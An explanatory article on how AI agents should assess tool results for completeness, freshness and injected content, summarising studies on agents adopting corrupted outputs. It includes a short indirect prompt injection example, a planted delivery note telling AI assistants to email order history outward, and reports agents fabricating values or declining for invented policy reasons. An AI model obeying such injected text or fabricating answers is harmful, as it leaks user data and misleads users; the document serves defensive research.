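# Checking tool results before an AI agent relies on them: completeness, freshness, injected content, and how to measure whether the agent's trust is warranted

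## What it means for trust in a tool result to be warranted

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as search engines, databases, programs, and sometimes other models. The model writes a request, and a program carries it out and returns text or data, called the tool result, which the model reads before its next step. Agents use tool results both to write answers and to decide on actions, such as sending an email or issuing a refund, so a faulty result can cause harm outside the conversation.

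A silent failure is a tool result that reports success but does not correctly answer the request. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes a case in which coding agents ran a project's tests from an outdated path. The test program found no tests and exited with an error, but the agents had piped its output through `head` or `tail`, commands that keep only the first or last lines, so the shell reported success. In 19 of 40 runs with the model Sonnet, the agent's first check of its bug fix ran no tests.

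### The path of a tool result

Suppose a shop employee asks an agent how much one customer has spent in total. The customer has placed 340 orders worth $38,400, but the agent's order-search tool returns only 20 of them, worth $2,150. The results come from yesterday's copy of the shop's database, and someone has written in one order's delivery note that AI assistants must email this order history to an outside address.

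The model first turns the employee's words into a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and some arguments, here a customer number. The call goes to the harness, the program that runs the model's tool calls and decides what text the model receives. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, treats the model as untrusted, so a call is only a request that the harness may refuse, and treats tool results as untrusted too. If the harness accepts the call, it passes it to a wrapper, code that translates the call into a query to the order system's API (the interface that a system offers to other programs). The API reads the source, which is the database copy.

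Information gets lost on its way back to the model. The API returns 20 rows, its default page size, and a field with the total number of matches, 340. The formatter, which turns the tool's internal result into the text the model reads, prints the rows but drops the count. The harness may then cut the text further. Joshi describes two ways to handle very large output: truncate it, which loses the rest, or save all of it to a file and give the model a preview and the file's location.

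The defects in the example have different origins. The data was already old at the source, the API left out 320 orders, and the formatter left out the count. Someone probably planted the note through a checkout form, long before the agent made its request.

Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, traced real failures along this kind of path in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. They confirmed 91 silent failures by hand across 15 biological databases and similar resources, and placed 52 of them at the API and 25 at the wrapper. Few came from agents misreading a good result. The test cases came from a search for likely faults, so the counts are better evidence of where such failures occur than of how common they are. Improving only the model's judgment would have left most of these 91 failures in place.

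### Completeness, freshness and injected content

A result is complete if it contains everything requested and all of it has reached the model, or if it includes a statement of what is missing. The 20 rows are incomplete by this definition. If the formatter had printed "showing 20 of 340", the same rows would have counted as complete, because the definition is meant to catch shortfalls that the agent cannot see, and an agent that read that line would know it could not compute a total yet. Completeness also depends on the request. If the employee had wanted the latest 20 orders, and these were the latest 20, nothing would be missing.

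A tool result can be missing fields as well as rows. Singh and colleagues found that the API of BiGG Models, a database of metabolic models, returned an empty organism field for one model although the website showed the organism elsewhere. An agent could easily read the empty field as "organism unknown".

A result is fresh if it still describes the world when the agent uses it. Yesterday's copy of a customer's order history is stale if the customer has ordered or returned something since, but otherwise it is still fresh, so age alone doesn't determine freshness. A result can also become stale between the call and its use. An agent that reads a live balance at nine and pays out at noon is relying on a three-hour-old result.

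Injected content is text that a third party has placed in a tool result to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. Security researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection. The typed demand to email the order history is injected content, but a note asking the courier to leave the parcel with a neighbour is not, even though it is also an instruction. The attack works because models "can't reliably tell a user's instructions apart" from an attacker's, according to a March post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026). The post mentions a demonstration that used the description of a Google Calendar event. The data in a result with injected content can still be accurate, and all 20 amounts in the example could be correct.

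Even with all three defects fixed, the total can still be wrong. The tool may have looked up a different customer with the same name and returned a complete, current list of that customer's orders, with no injected text. Some amounts may be in euros. A clerk may have entered one order twice.

*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a deliberate version of the mistaken-identity case. The researchers let an agent's datasheet-reading tools run normally but made every call read from a decoy datasheet. Rules that only checked whether the agent had used its tools could not catch this, because it had used them. Singh and colleagues found a case that arose naturally. The search in ChIP-Atlas, a biological database, returns similar matches instead of exact ones, and in one test it could not distinguish a molecule from its chemically modified form. The results of such a search can be complete, current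 and free of injected content and still concern the wrong molecule.

### Warrant and luck

Trusting a result here means building on it without further checking. This is a behaviour, so we can identify it without settling what the model believes. The log shows whether the agent answered "$2,150" or asked for more rows first.

Trust in a tool result is warranted when the agent has good enough evidence for the way it uses the result. The idea comes from research on people's trust in machines. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls a person's trust in an AI model warranted if the model's trustworthiness caused it. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) contrasts warranted trust with trust that is right by coincidence.

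An agent cannot observe a tool's trustworthiness, only signs of it, which is why the definition for tool results refers to evidence. One consequence takes some getting used to. Evidence can be good and the result wrong anyway, so warrant and correctness come apart in both directions:

| | The result is right | The result is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Good evidence** | The tool returns 340 current rows for the right customer, and a separate count also gives 340. Trust is warranted. | Rows and count agree, but a clerk entered one order twice. Trust is warranted and the total is wrong. |
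| **Poor evidence** | The tool returns 20 rows and no count, and this customer happens to have 20 orders. The agent is lucky. | The tool returns 20 rows and no count, and the customer has 340 orders. Trust is unwarranted and the total is wrong. |

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that appropriate trust need not be warranted. The lower left cell covers this case, which causes trouble in testing because grading only final answers gives the lucky agent full credit and marks down the agent that did everything it could but was given a result with a clerk's typing error. For the coding agents above, outdated paths changed what they did but not whether they fixed the bug, so a score based only on the delivered code would not have shown the difference.

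Distrust can also be unwarranted. An agent that has 340 rows and a matching row count, then queries the database four more times, spends time and money on doubt that its evidence does not support.

### The same evidence for different uses

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* treats trust as always being trust in a machine to keep a particular contract, meaning a stated thing it is supposed to do. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) also treats trustworthiness as dependent on context. For a tool result, the most important context is what the agent is about to do with it.

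Suppose the formatter does print "showing 20 of 340, newest first, as of yesterday". If the employee wants a rough idea of what the customer has been buying lately, the agent can summarise those rows without fetching more. But if the employee wants to pay the customer a 2% rebate on everything they have ever spent, using only those rows would produce a payment of $43 when $768 is due. The same result therefore warrants trust for the summary but not for the payment. How much evidence a payment needs depends on the harm an error would do and the resources extra checks would take.

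Instead of gathering more evidence, the agent can claim less. If refunds do not appear as negative orders, the sum of some of the orders cannot exceed the sum of all of them, so the agent may report that the customer had spent at least $2,150 as of yesterday. That is a much weaker answer than the employee asked for, but the evidence supports it.

### Faults the agent can and cannot discover

Whether an agent could have noticed a fault depends on where the evidence of it appears. Some faults are visible in the result itself, meaning that the evidence is in the text that reached the model. Examples are an error flag, the line "showing 20 of 340", yesterday's date at the top, and the planted demand in the delivery note. The model may still overlook the evidence or obey the planted demand.

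Other faults come to light only through a further query. Twenty rows with no count look exactly like the complete record of a customer with 20 orders. The agent has to ask for a second page, request a count, or look the customer up somewhere else. (A round number such as 20 is a reason to be suspicious, but no more than that.)

The agent cannot discover the remaining faults with the tools it has. If the clerk's duplicate looks like a real order and no other record exists, no query will expose it. An agent may also be unable to detect gaps in an interface. Singh and colleagues report that the website of AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, shows probabilities for two kinds of biological activity that its API omits. They looked for such gaps by comparing websites, documentation, APIs and wrappers, which an agent with access only to the API cannot do.

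Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, instead separates faults that raise an explicit error from faults that return a well-formed wrong value. Agents treated the explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials and the wrong values in 58.8%. Most of these wrong values are faults that a further query can reveal. Each fault occurred once and left the underlying data intact, so an agent that repeated the lookup would have received the true value.

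Builders can change which faults an agent is able to detect. For example, adding a tool that counts orders lets the agent check for a shortfall it previously had no way to find. If the formatter also prints the count, the agent can see the shortfall in the first result. When the agent has no way to detect a fault, accepting the result isn't careless, and whoever runs the tool or the source has to fix the problem.

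### What a result carries as evidence

A tool result might carry evidence such as a status, an error flag, a total, a time and the name of its source. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for servers to offer tools to language models, defines only some of these for tool results in its current revision (28 July 2026).

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires every result to have a status field, `resultType`. The value `complete` means that the request succeeded and the result contains the final content, but the data may be partial. A result with only 20 of 340 rows is still marked `complete`, and if an older server omits the field, the client must assume `complete`.

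A separate flag, `isError`, marks failures such as a broken API or an invalid date. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the sample response to an invalid departure date has `isError` set to true and `resultType` set to `complete`. A harness that checks only `resultType` will therefore treat that failure as a success.

There is no standard field for totals. Model Context Protocol's *Pagination* (2026) defines a marker, `nextCursor`, for when more results exist, but only for four operations that list what a server offers, such as its available tools. The marker does not cover tool calls.

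In the Model Context Protocol, a tool result may include a `lastModified` date for each item of content. The protocol's main freshness field, `ttlMs`, gives the number of milliseconds for which a client may regard a response as fresh. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) requires this field on lists and on reads of stored resources, but not on tool calls. Even where the field applies, the specification presents it as a hint, since the data may change before the time runs out.

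As for the source, servers should attach their name and version in a field called `serverInfo`. The protocol does not verify this information, and the specification advises against relying on it for security decisions. The field identifies the server, not the database behind it, so in the example it would not show that the rows came from yesterday's copy.

No standard field marks part of a tool result as written by an outsider. A tool's definition can include `openWorldHint`, which signals that the tool deals with outside material and that its output deserves scrutiny, but the hint applies to the whole tool, not to a single delivery note. A proposal for trust and sensitivity labels was still a draft in March 2026, and no title in the Model Context Protocol index of accepted and final proposals refers to such labels.

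Tool authors can fill many of these gaps. MCP lets a tool declare an output schema, a formal description of the fields its structured results must have, and clients should validate results against it. The order tool's schema could require the number of matches, the date of the copy and the name of the database. Validation would then reject a result with no count, but it wouldn't catch a wrong count. The new fields also wouldn't help the agent if the harness passed the model only the 20 rows.

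## How often agents accept wrong results when nothing checks them

Before adding a check, a builder needs to know how often the agent accepts bad results without one. Experimenters usually measure this by letting the agent call its tool, changing only the part of the result that answers the question, and seeing whether the change reaches the final answer. The wrong value therefore arrives in the normal format with a success status. Because the experimenter chose the wrong value, it is easy to distinguish from the agent's own mistakes.

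*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min et al., 2024) tested how five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, handle a broken calculator. The models were given 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), with calculator outputs that had a digit replaced, digits added or removed, or the sign flipped. An answer of 25 might become 21, 205 or −25. Accuracy fell by up to 47% compared with using no calculator, and the models often copied the wrong number and made up a justification for it.

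A short warning that the tool can give incorrect answers helped some models a lot. When the models reasoned step by step, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy with the broken calculator from 46% to 81%, but GPT-4's only from 86% to 89%. Sun and colleagues also asked the models only to accept or reject outputs, half of which were correct. GPT-4 judged 91% to 97% of them correctly, depending on the prompt. After being warned, the smaller models also started rejecting many correct outputs.

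### Fourteen models and three corrupted tools

In the calculator tests, the output was already in the prompt, so the models never called a tool. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested agents that make their own tool calls. They gave 14 models, including versions of Qwen, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek, one of three tools: web search, a sub-agent (a second language model that does part of the task), or a program that runs code.

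The search task used 418 factual questions from FreshQA, a question set that records how quickly each answer changes. Agents wrote their own queries, and another model rewrote the real search results to support a wrong answer before the agents saw them. Some wrong answers were plausible, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. Others were answers to a different question, such as "11" for the chancellor's name. A third set were made-up names and absurd numbers.

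In the sub-agent task, agents had to summarise papers and novels, and the sub-agent returned five sentences about each document but not the document's text. The researchers either replaced one main claim with a false one or added a false claim to the true ones.

The code task consisted of 300 arithmetic problems. After the agent's program ran, the researchers multiplied or divided every number in its output by a factor r = 1 + p/100, and in half of the problems they also flipped the sign. p ranged from 1 to 100, so r ranged from 1.01 to 2. In a cruder version, p ranged from 101 to 10,000 and r from 2.01 to 101. If the true answer is 50 and p is 10, the agent reads 55, 45.45, −55 or −45.45.

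Yang and colleagues report two measures. The adoption rate is how often the agent carries the corrupted value into its final answer, among runs where it saw that value. For code, they counted every run, even if the agent ran no code. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

| Tool and corruption | Adoption rate | Override rate |
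|---|---|---|
| Search, plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Search, answer to another question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Search, made-up name or absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent, one claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent, false claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code, numbers changed by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code, numbers changed by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

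These figures are averages over the 14 models. No model resisted corruption in all three tools. For example, Muse Glimmer adopted only 4.9% of the subtler code errors but 67.7% of the plausible search errors.

The rates also depend a lot on the kind of error. Agents accepted made-up answers about three times as often as answers to other questions, probably because a made-up name looks like an answer. In the subtler code condition, they adopted 56.3% of wrong numbers that kept the right sign and 14.7% of those with the sign flipped. The 35.5% in the table is an average of the two, and a test without sign flips would have produced a much higher figure for the same agents. We also can't tell from the table which tool agents trust most, because no one has matched the difficulty of the errors across tools.

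Yang and colleagues repeated the search test on 90 questions with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Adoption rates for plausible wrong answers ranged from 48.9% to 59.3%, and override rates from 33.3% to 40.0%. The sample is small, so the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate is wide, from 13.6% to 54.5%. The study also used only one unaided attempt to decide whether a model could answer a question. The results show that these stronger models often accept wrong search results, but don't support a ranking of the four.

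Errors from different tools can also compound. In one extension, six models had to find a fact about a literary work, look up a number associated with it and do a calculation. They solved over 98% of these tasks when the tools returned correct results, but only 26.2% when the sub-agent and the code tool both returned wrong ones, and 19.8% when search and the code tool did.

### Noticing a wrong result without rejecting it

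The evidence suggests that agents often notice something is wrong, so a failure to notice may not fully explain these rates. Agents tended to make more tool calls when the results were corrupt, and with the code tool this held for nearly every model.

The reasoning that models write before answering is more direct evidence. Yang and colleagues examined it in runs where the agent went on to adopt a plausible wrong value. In the code task, two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 87.9% and 96.0% of these runs, but some of these mentions were about matters such as rounding, so not all of these agents had detected the planted error. The Qwen models wrote down the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2% of the runs but still reported the wrong one. The two GPT models tested mentioned a conflict in fewer than 15% of runs on either task, but they expose only summaries of their reasoning, so they may have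 detected conflicts more often.

Across search and code, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted a corrupted value (1,085 of 25,659) included a warning to the user. Most of the warnings came from Muse Glimmer, which warned in about half of its search answers that adopted one. Without Muse Glimmer, the rate was 1.5%.

For three models, the researchers also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations. It distinguished correct from corrupted code results that the model had just accepted, almost without error. This suggests that accepted errors leave a trace inside the model even when the answer shows none. But the classifier may have picked up on features such as an unexpected minus sign, so the finding doesn't show that the model represented the result as wrong or used the information.

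### When following the tool is reasonable

A high adoption rate doesn't by itself show that agents trust tools too much. People add search to an agent because its memory is incomplete and out of date, and an agent that always relied on its memory over search results would be useless for recent events. Adoption of plausible wrong answers rose from 59.7% on facts that never change to 76.6% on fast-changing ones, as expected if agents rely more on search where their memory is less reliable.

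Rough arithmetic suggests that this defence is strong. Six of the models answered 94.2% of questions correctly with correct search results and averaged about 53% without search. An agent that always followed search would therefore give more correct answers than one that never used it, as long as fewer than about 44% of searches returned a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues did not measure how often real searches mislead, but the rate is probably lower than that, since few people would keep using a search engine that was wrong so often.

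The agents also couldn't check the search results, because every further search returned the same wrong answer. The only evidence against it was the model's own memory. For summaries of papers published after the models' training, the agents lacked even that, and they didn't have the papers' text either. It's hard to call their trust misplaced when they adopted 55.4% of the replaced claims about these papers.

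The override rate partly addresses this objection because it leaves out questions the model could not answer alone, and it is still above 50% for plausible search errors. It is also nearly the same for facts that never change (53.9%) and for fast-changing ones (56.1%), so agents were not just allowing for the possibility that the facts had changed. Without a tool, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth. After reading corrupted search results, several switched to Albert II, a monkey that reached space earlier but never went into orbit.

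But two correct answers out of three are weak evidence that a model can reliably answer a question. A model that gets a question right half the time has a 50% chance of passing this filter, and one that gets it right a third of the time has a 26% chance. Some of the "correct" answers that the tool displaced were therefore guesses that were reasonable to drop.

In another extension, agents answered four-option questions about long documents using a sub-agent's report, and the override rate was 91.9%. Without the report or any access to the document, they averaged 40.3% correct. Random guessing would get at least two of three attempts right on 16% of such questions. When the reports were accurate, agents scored 99.2%, so relying on them was the sensible policy even though it failed on the corrupted ones.

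The override rate also relies on an answer key, which the agent doesn't have, to identify cases where memory was right and the tool was wrong. An agent that remembers who holds an office can't tell from memory alone whether that person has since left. If newer search results name someone else, the evidence may favour the search even when the memory is correct. Whether trust is warranted depends on what the agent could have known at the time, so a better test would ask each question many times without the tool, then compare override rates for answers the model gives every time with rates for answers it gives only sometimes.

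The code results are the best evidence of misplaced trust. The models solved 85.3% of the problems alone, and an agent could have exposed the fault by running a program that prints the number 1, because the corruption changed every number. When Yang and colleagues gave six models the same wrong numbers in a user's message instead of a tool result, adoption fell from 40.2% to 1.8%, and override from 39.4% to 0.2%. The models could evidently reject these numbers when they did the sums themselves. However, the tool version also told the agent to use the tool, so some of the difference may be obedience to that instruction. With search and the sub-agent, adoption was about the same whether the wrong content came from the tool or the user.

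Accepting a wrong result is easier to excuse than failing to warn the user about the conflict. An agent that can't decide between its memory and a search result can still report that they disagree, and should do so whichever is right.

### Whether stronger models trust tools more

Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted fewer wrong values than smaller ones from the same family, though not with every tool. Gemma's 31-billion-parameter model adopted 66.0% of plausible search errors, compared with 78.9% for its 12-billion-parameter model. With the code tool, the larger of two open GPT models adopted slightly more wrong numbers than the smaller (58.0% against 54.6%).

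Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, report the opposite trend. Their agents had to assign research papers to one of 40 subjects with the help of a graph neural network, a model that makes predictions from a paper's text and its citation links. This uncorrupted tool was often wrong, with an accuracy between 30% and 71% depending on how many of a paper's neighbours in the citation network shared its subject. Agents built on Qwen2.5 agreed with the tool 60% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters and 98% of the time at 7 billion.

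This is weak evidence that greater capability makes agents more likely to accept wrong results. Agreement had already reached 97% at 3 billion parameters, and Wang and Vemuri tested nothing above 7 billion. Mistral and OLMo, two other models with about 7 billion parameters, agreed with the tool only 53% and 60% of the time. The prompt told agents to consult the tool, so the smallest models may have agreed less often because they were worse at following instructions.

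Much of the agreement looks justified. The tool was more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter model working alone for every group of papers, for example 71% against 42% in the easiest group. Mistral and OLMo lost accuracy by departing from the tool, scoring 32% and 36% where the tool alone scored 49%. Wang and Vemuri point out that an agent with a different tool, which listed the subjects of neighbouring papers, reached 81% in the easiest group. But the agents that followed the neural network did not have that tool.

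The agents did neglect one source of evidence, a score meant to flag papers on which the network was likely to be wrong. They had enough calls left to request it, but in 83% of cases the 7-billion-parameter model made a single call, read the predicted subject and stopped. Wang and Vemuri did not test whether agents that used the score would have done better.

### What prompts, labels and training change

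Yang and colleagues then tried to reduce adoption, most simply by adding a sentence or two to the prompt. The "compare" instruction was to weigh the result against what the agent already knew, "verify" was to look for independent evidence if they conflicted, and "disclose" was to tell the user about any conflict. The researchers also measured accuracy with correct results, since an agent can lower its adoption rate by distrusting everything. The table gives averages over six models, with plausible errors in the corrupted runs.

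| Tool and measure | No addition | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, adoption of wrong results | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Search, accuracy with correct results | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Sub-agent, adoption of wrong results | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Sub-agent, accuracy with correct results | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Code, adoption of wrong results | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |
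| Code, accuracy with correct results | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The "Compare" prompt lowered adoption of wrong results most for search and the sub-agent, but it also lowered accuracy when results were correct. Most of the loss in search came from one model, Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy with correct results dropped from 90.7% to 71.5%. With this prompt, it also received the planted wrong answer on only 204 of 418 questions, far fewer than before, so it probably skipped many searches and answered from memory.

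The "verify" instruction had almost no downside, and Yang and colleagues recommend it as a starting point. Its benefit in search was small, partly because further searches could only return the same wrong answer. An agent with access to an independent source might benefit more. The effect also varied widely between models. In the code task, "verify" roughly halved GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate, from 60.4% to 31.3%, but had no effect on the 31-billion-parameter Gemma model. Builders should therefore test the wording on the model they plan to use.

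Tool providers can label each result with its reliability or source. When the prompt told agents to consider the labels, marking corrupted search results as low-reliability reduced adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%, and marking them as high-reliability left it almost unchanged at 74.9%. Naming a source such as Reuters or Reddit had a similarly small effect. Without the instruction, no label made a statistically significant difference on average. The experiment labeled only corrupted results, so it didn't measure how many correct answers an agent would lose if a provider wrongly marked good results as unreliable.

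Training did not help much either. Fine-tuning three models on examples of good behaviour, including some in which an agent resisted a wrong result, raised adoption of wrong results in two models and lowered all three models' accuracy when results were correct. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, did best, but at most it reduced adoption from 83.1% to 78.4%, and accuracy fell by 1.7 points. It used only 327 pairs, so these results are weak evidence of what a large developer could achieve.

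The last remedy was steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it writes. Yang and colleagues took the average difference between activations after corrupted and correct code results and added some of it to the model's activations. Adding a small amount cut Qwen3-30B's adoption of corrupted results from 58% to 45% and left its accuracy with correct results at 100%. The largest amount cut adoption to 3%, which would look best if adoption were the only measure, but it also cut accuracy with correct results to 10%.

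### Values the tool never returned

Agents also sometimes make up a value when a tool returns no usable one. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked for facts such as an account balance, forced the model to call a tool, and made every call return something unusable. Their benchmark has 1,024 items and eight types of failure. The main results cover the 688 items for which the tool was supposed to hold the requested fact.

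With a typical deployment prompt, 14.10% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses were dishonest by the researchers' definition, meaning that the model either stated a value the result did not support or declined for a made-up reason, such as a policy. The rate was 0.0% when the tool reported an error and 45.3% when it reported "ok" but returned a redacted value. This matches Kraishan's finding that agents handle explicit errors much better than silent ones. The dishonest responses include some that passed on unreadable text as if it were the balance, so not all of them were inventions. A separate study, *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), found that partial data triggered invented answers most often.

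Sethi and colleagues cut the rate from 14.10% to 0.87% by having the model write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before its answer. Telling the model to check the result, without giving it a way to declare failure, only cut the rate to 6.54%. The researchers conclude that models need an explicit alternative to answering. That is plausible, but the successful instruction also listed what counts as a failure, including nulls and redacted text, which may explain part of the gain. The same instruction worked with the standard prompts of three agent frameworks. With CrewAI's, the rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09%. A harness can also read the status line and stop a failed result from going further.

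Most of this evidence comes from one model and simulated tools, and the researchers checked the grading model against human labels on only 30 examples. A more serious limit for anyone who wants to use the status line is that every result in the benchmark was unusable. A model that always wrote `FAILED` and reported a failure would have got a perfect score, so the status line still needs testing on usable results.

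## Checking that nothing is missing from a result

Half a list of orders looks like a whole one, so an agent has less reason to stop and report a failure than it would with a redacted account balance, which looks wrong. Singh and colleagues found in their audit of scientific tools that their agent generally told the user when a login failed or a service was down, but often didn't mention that a wrapper might have cut a result short. Missing data or fields were also the most common type of failure they confirmed.

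### Three places where data go missing

Many tools cap the number of results they return. *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (Bai, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that had to find a paper on data quality by researchers at the University of the Balearic Islands. The database linked 66 researchers to the university, but the tool for listing linked records returned at most 20 per call, and the agent never found the right paper. The tool prints the total number of matches, so an agent can see that some are missing. The agent can't request the next 20, but it can narrow the search with a keyword or another filter.

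The code that formats a tool's output can hide a limit on how many results the tool fetches. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant that the Pilsudski Institute in New York runs on an archive of 17,807 historical documents. Its date search fetched at most 20 documents, and the formatter counted only those. The output for 1920 therefore began "Found 20 document(s)", although 4,772 documents matched. The archive held more than 20 matching documents for each of 90 different years.

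The same system also hid a limit on how much text it searched. Its tool for finding a word in a document scanned only the first million characters of each field, but when it found nothing, the output read "Searched the FULL text". Fourteen documents were longer than this, and seven of them contained words that first appeared after the limit. One such word began at character 1,000,072.

Even a complete and well-formatted result can lose data in the harness. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) studies an agent that diagnoses computer faults from records of Linux kernel activity. Over 720 runs, its harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results at a fixed length. The model had room for more text, since the longest prompt filled only 5.75% of its context window (the amount of text it can read at once).

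The results were in JSON and their fields always came in the same order, so the harness deleted whatever came last, however important it was. In the results it cut, an early list reached the model in 99.3% of calls and a later one in only 4.7%. When Sehgal and colleagues replayed the cut on a result from a production system, it kept 30 of the 118 records in the early list and none of the 128 in the later one, which held the evidence of the fault.

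You can't detect this kind of loss from a log of only what the model received. The researchers could measure it because their transcripts stored each full result alongside the text sent to the model. Builders should log both. A harness may also delete a result after the model has read it. Joshi describes harnesses that blank out old results when the context window fills up, and warns that this can remove earlier answers and plans that the agent still needs.

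### Five checks and what they miss

These checks should run on the final text, after the formatter and harness have processed it. Otherwise a result can pass a check inside the wrapper and lose rows afterwards.

The simplest check is to count the rows and compare them with the total number of matches. If the order tool from the shop example prints "showing 20 of 340", a few lines of code can detect that 320 orders are missing. But the check only works if the total includes every match. A result that says "Found 20 document(s)" and lists 20 documents will pass even if more matched, because the formatter counted only the documents it was given. Matching counts also don't show that each row has all its fields, so the rows need to be checked against an output schema too.

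If rows are missing or the result has a marker that more results exist, the harness or the agent can request more pages and join them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, had models propose changes to their own harnesses and kept only changes that passed tests. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks across several apps, the changes included a rule to go through every page when a result showed a total or such a marker. Pass rates rose by 10 to 41 percentage points, depending on the model. The models made other changes at the same time, so we can't tell how much the paging rule contributed.

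Paging can't help when a tool offers no next page or the formatter drops the marker. It can also miss rows if the data change partway through. Suppose the order tool lists 20 orders per page, newest first, and the customer places another order just after the agent reads page 1. Every older order moves down one place, so the last order on page 1 appears again at the top of page 2. An agent that stops after 17 pages has the 340 rows it expected, but one is a duplicate and the customer's oldest order is missing. The agent can catch this by counting distinct order numbers instead of rows.

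The next check is whether the result's structure is complete. A JSON parser rejects text with unclosed brackets. It would have flagged all 3,827 results that the kernel agent's harness cut, because none of them was still valid JSON. The parser has to read the whole text, because some harnesses keep both ends of a long result and a check for a closing bracket at the end could miss the cut. Sehgal and colleagues surveyed seven agent frameworks and found that smolagents deletes the middle of any result over 20,000 characters, while langchain-core keeps only the first 500 characters of tool output.

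Valid structure shows only that the text doesn't break off in the middle of a record. A tool that returns only 20 of 340 orders still closes its brackets properly. So does a harness that shortens results by dropping whole rows, which is how the researchers fixed theirs. In a replay of 864 recorded results, the old method broke the structure of every result over the limit, and the new one broke none. The new method is better for the model, which now gets part of every list, but a parser can no longer detect that rows are missing. Plain text, such as a log, has no brackets to check.

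A harness that shortens a result should therefore leave a notice that a check can search for. The harness that Bai and colleagues used shortened any command output longer than 18,000 bytes or 1,800 lines. The model received the beginning and end of the output, with a notice in between that gave the number of bytes omitted, the path to a file with the complete output, and some commands for reading it.

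Agents may be more likely to narrow a request when a truncation notice includes practical advice. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) examined 600 published runs of coding agents, in which 518 of 56,164 tool results contained a truncation notice. Of these notices, 468 included advice, such as narrowing the search with `grep -n`, and 50 didn't. Agents narrowed their request in the next step 76.9% of the time after a notice with advice and 44.0% of the time after one without. This wasn't an experiment, so the two kinds of notice may have come from different tools or tasks. The data also don't show whether the agents recovered the missing text.

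Saving the full output to a file also has drawbacks. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), agents ran a chemistry simulator whose reports can exceed 800,000 characters. The harness either gave the agent a shortened report or saved the report to a file that the agent could read through an outline. Agents computed the correct value about as often both ways, but they gave it as their answer less often when they had to retrieve it from the file. Joshi also points out that saved files may contain secrets that the harness has not redacted.

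Searching a result for truncation notices will miss any cut made without one. Jeffries found an example in Hermes, an open-source agent system whose file search shortened matching lines to 500 characters without marking the cut.

The last check is to query the source separately for the number of matching records. This takes an extra call, but it can reveal a cap even when the result has no total, page marker or notice. The count should avoid the code that may be at fault, because a search tool asked to count orders might fetch 20 and count those. The count also repeats any mistake in the request. If the customer number is wrong, the count can match the number of rows even though both are for the wrong customer. They can also match when both are wrong because an API ignores a filter.

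Empty results need extra care because they contain no rows to count. Joshi suggests replacing an empty result with a sentence such as "(completed with no output)" so it doesn't look like a failure. That shows that the tool ran, but not how far it searched. Jeffries found a tool in OpenClaw, another open-source agent system, that reported a message as not found when the message was outside the recent history the tool had searched. An empty result should include the range the tool searched.

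### How the formatter's wording changes what agents claim

To test how much wording matters, Jeffries took 40 tool calls with known answers and wrote up each result in two ways. The original wording left out a limitation that the clear wording stated. Several of the original texts came from formatters that had been in use. Ten cases concerned how much text the tool had searched, and ten concerned the total number of matches. The others involved estimated page numbers and identifiers that could belong to either of two numbering systems.

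Three models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) answered a question about each result five times per wording, for a total of 1,200 runs. Two grading models checked the answers for claims that the archive contradicted or the evidence could not support. They agreed on 96% of answers, and a human settled the rest. The table leaves out eight cases that Jeffries used to refine the grading, so each percentage is out of 120 answers.

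| What the original wording left out | Unsupported claims, original wording | Unsupported claims, clear wording |
|---|---|---|
| The limit on how much text the tool searched | 100% | 8% |
| The total number of matches | 62% | 0% |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an identifier belonged to | 100% | 94% |

The rate for missing totals started lower partly because the graders accepted statements such as "the search found 20 documents" and objected only when an agent presented 20 as the number in the whole archive. The remaining page-number errors occurred because the clear wording labelled one page number as an estimate, but the same line contained a second number derived from the same guess, and agents sometimes treated that one as exact.

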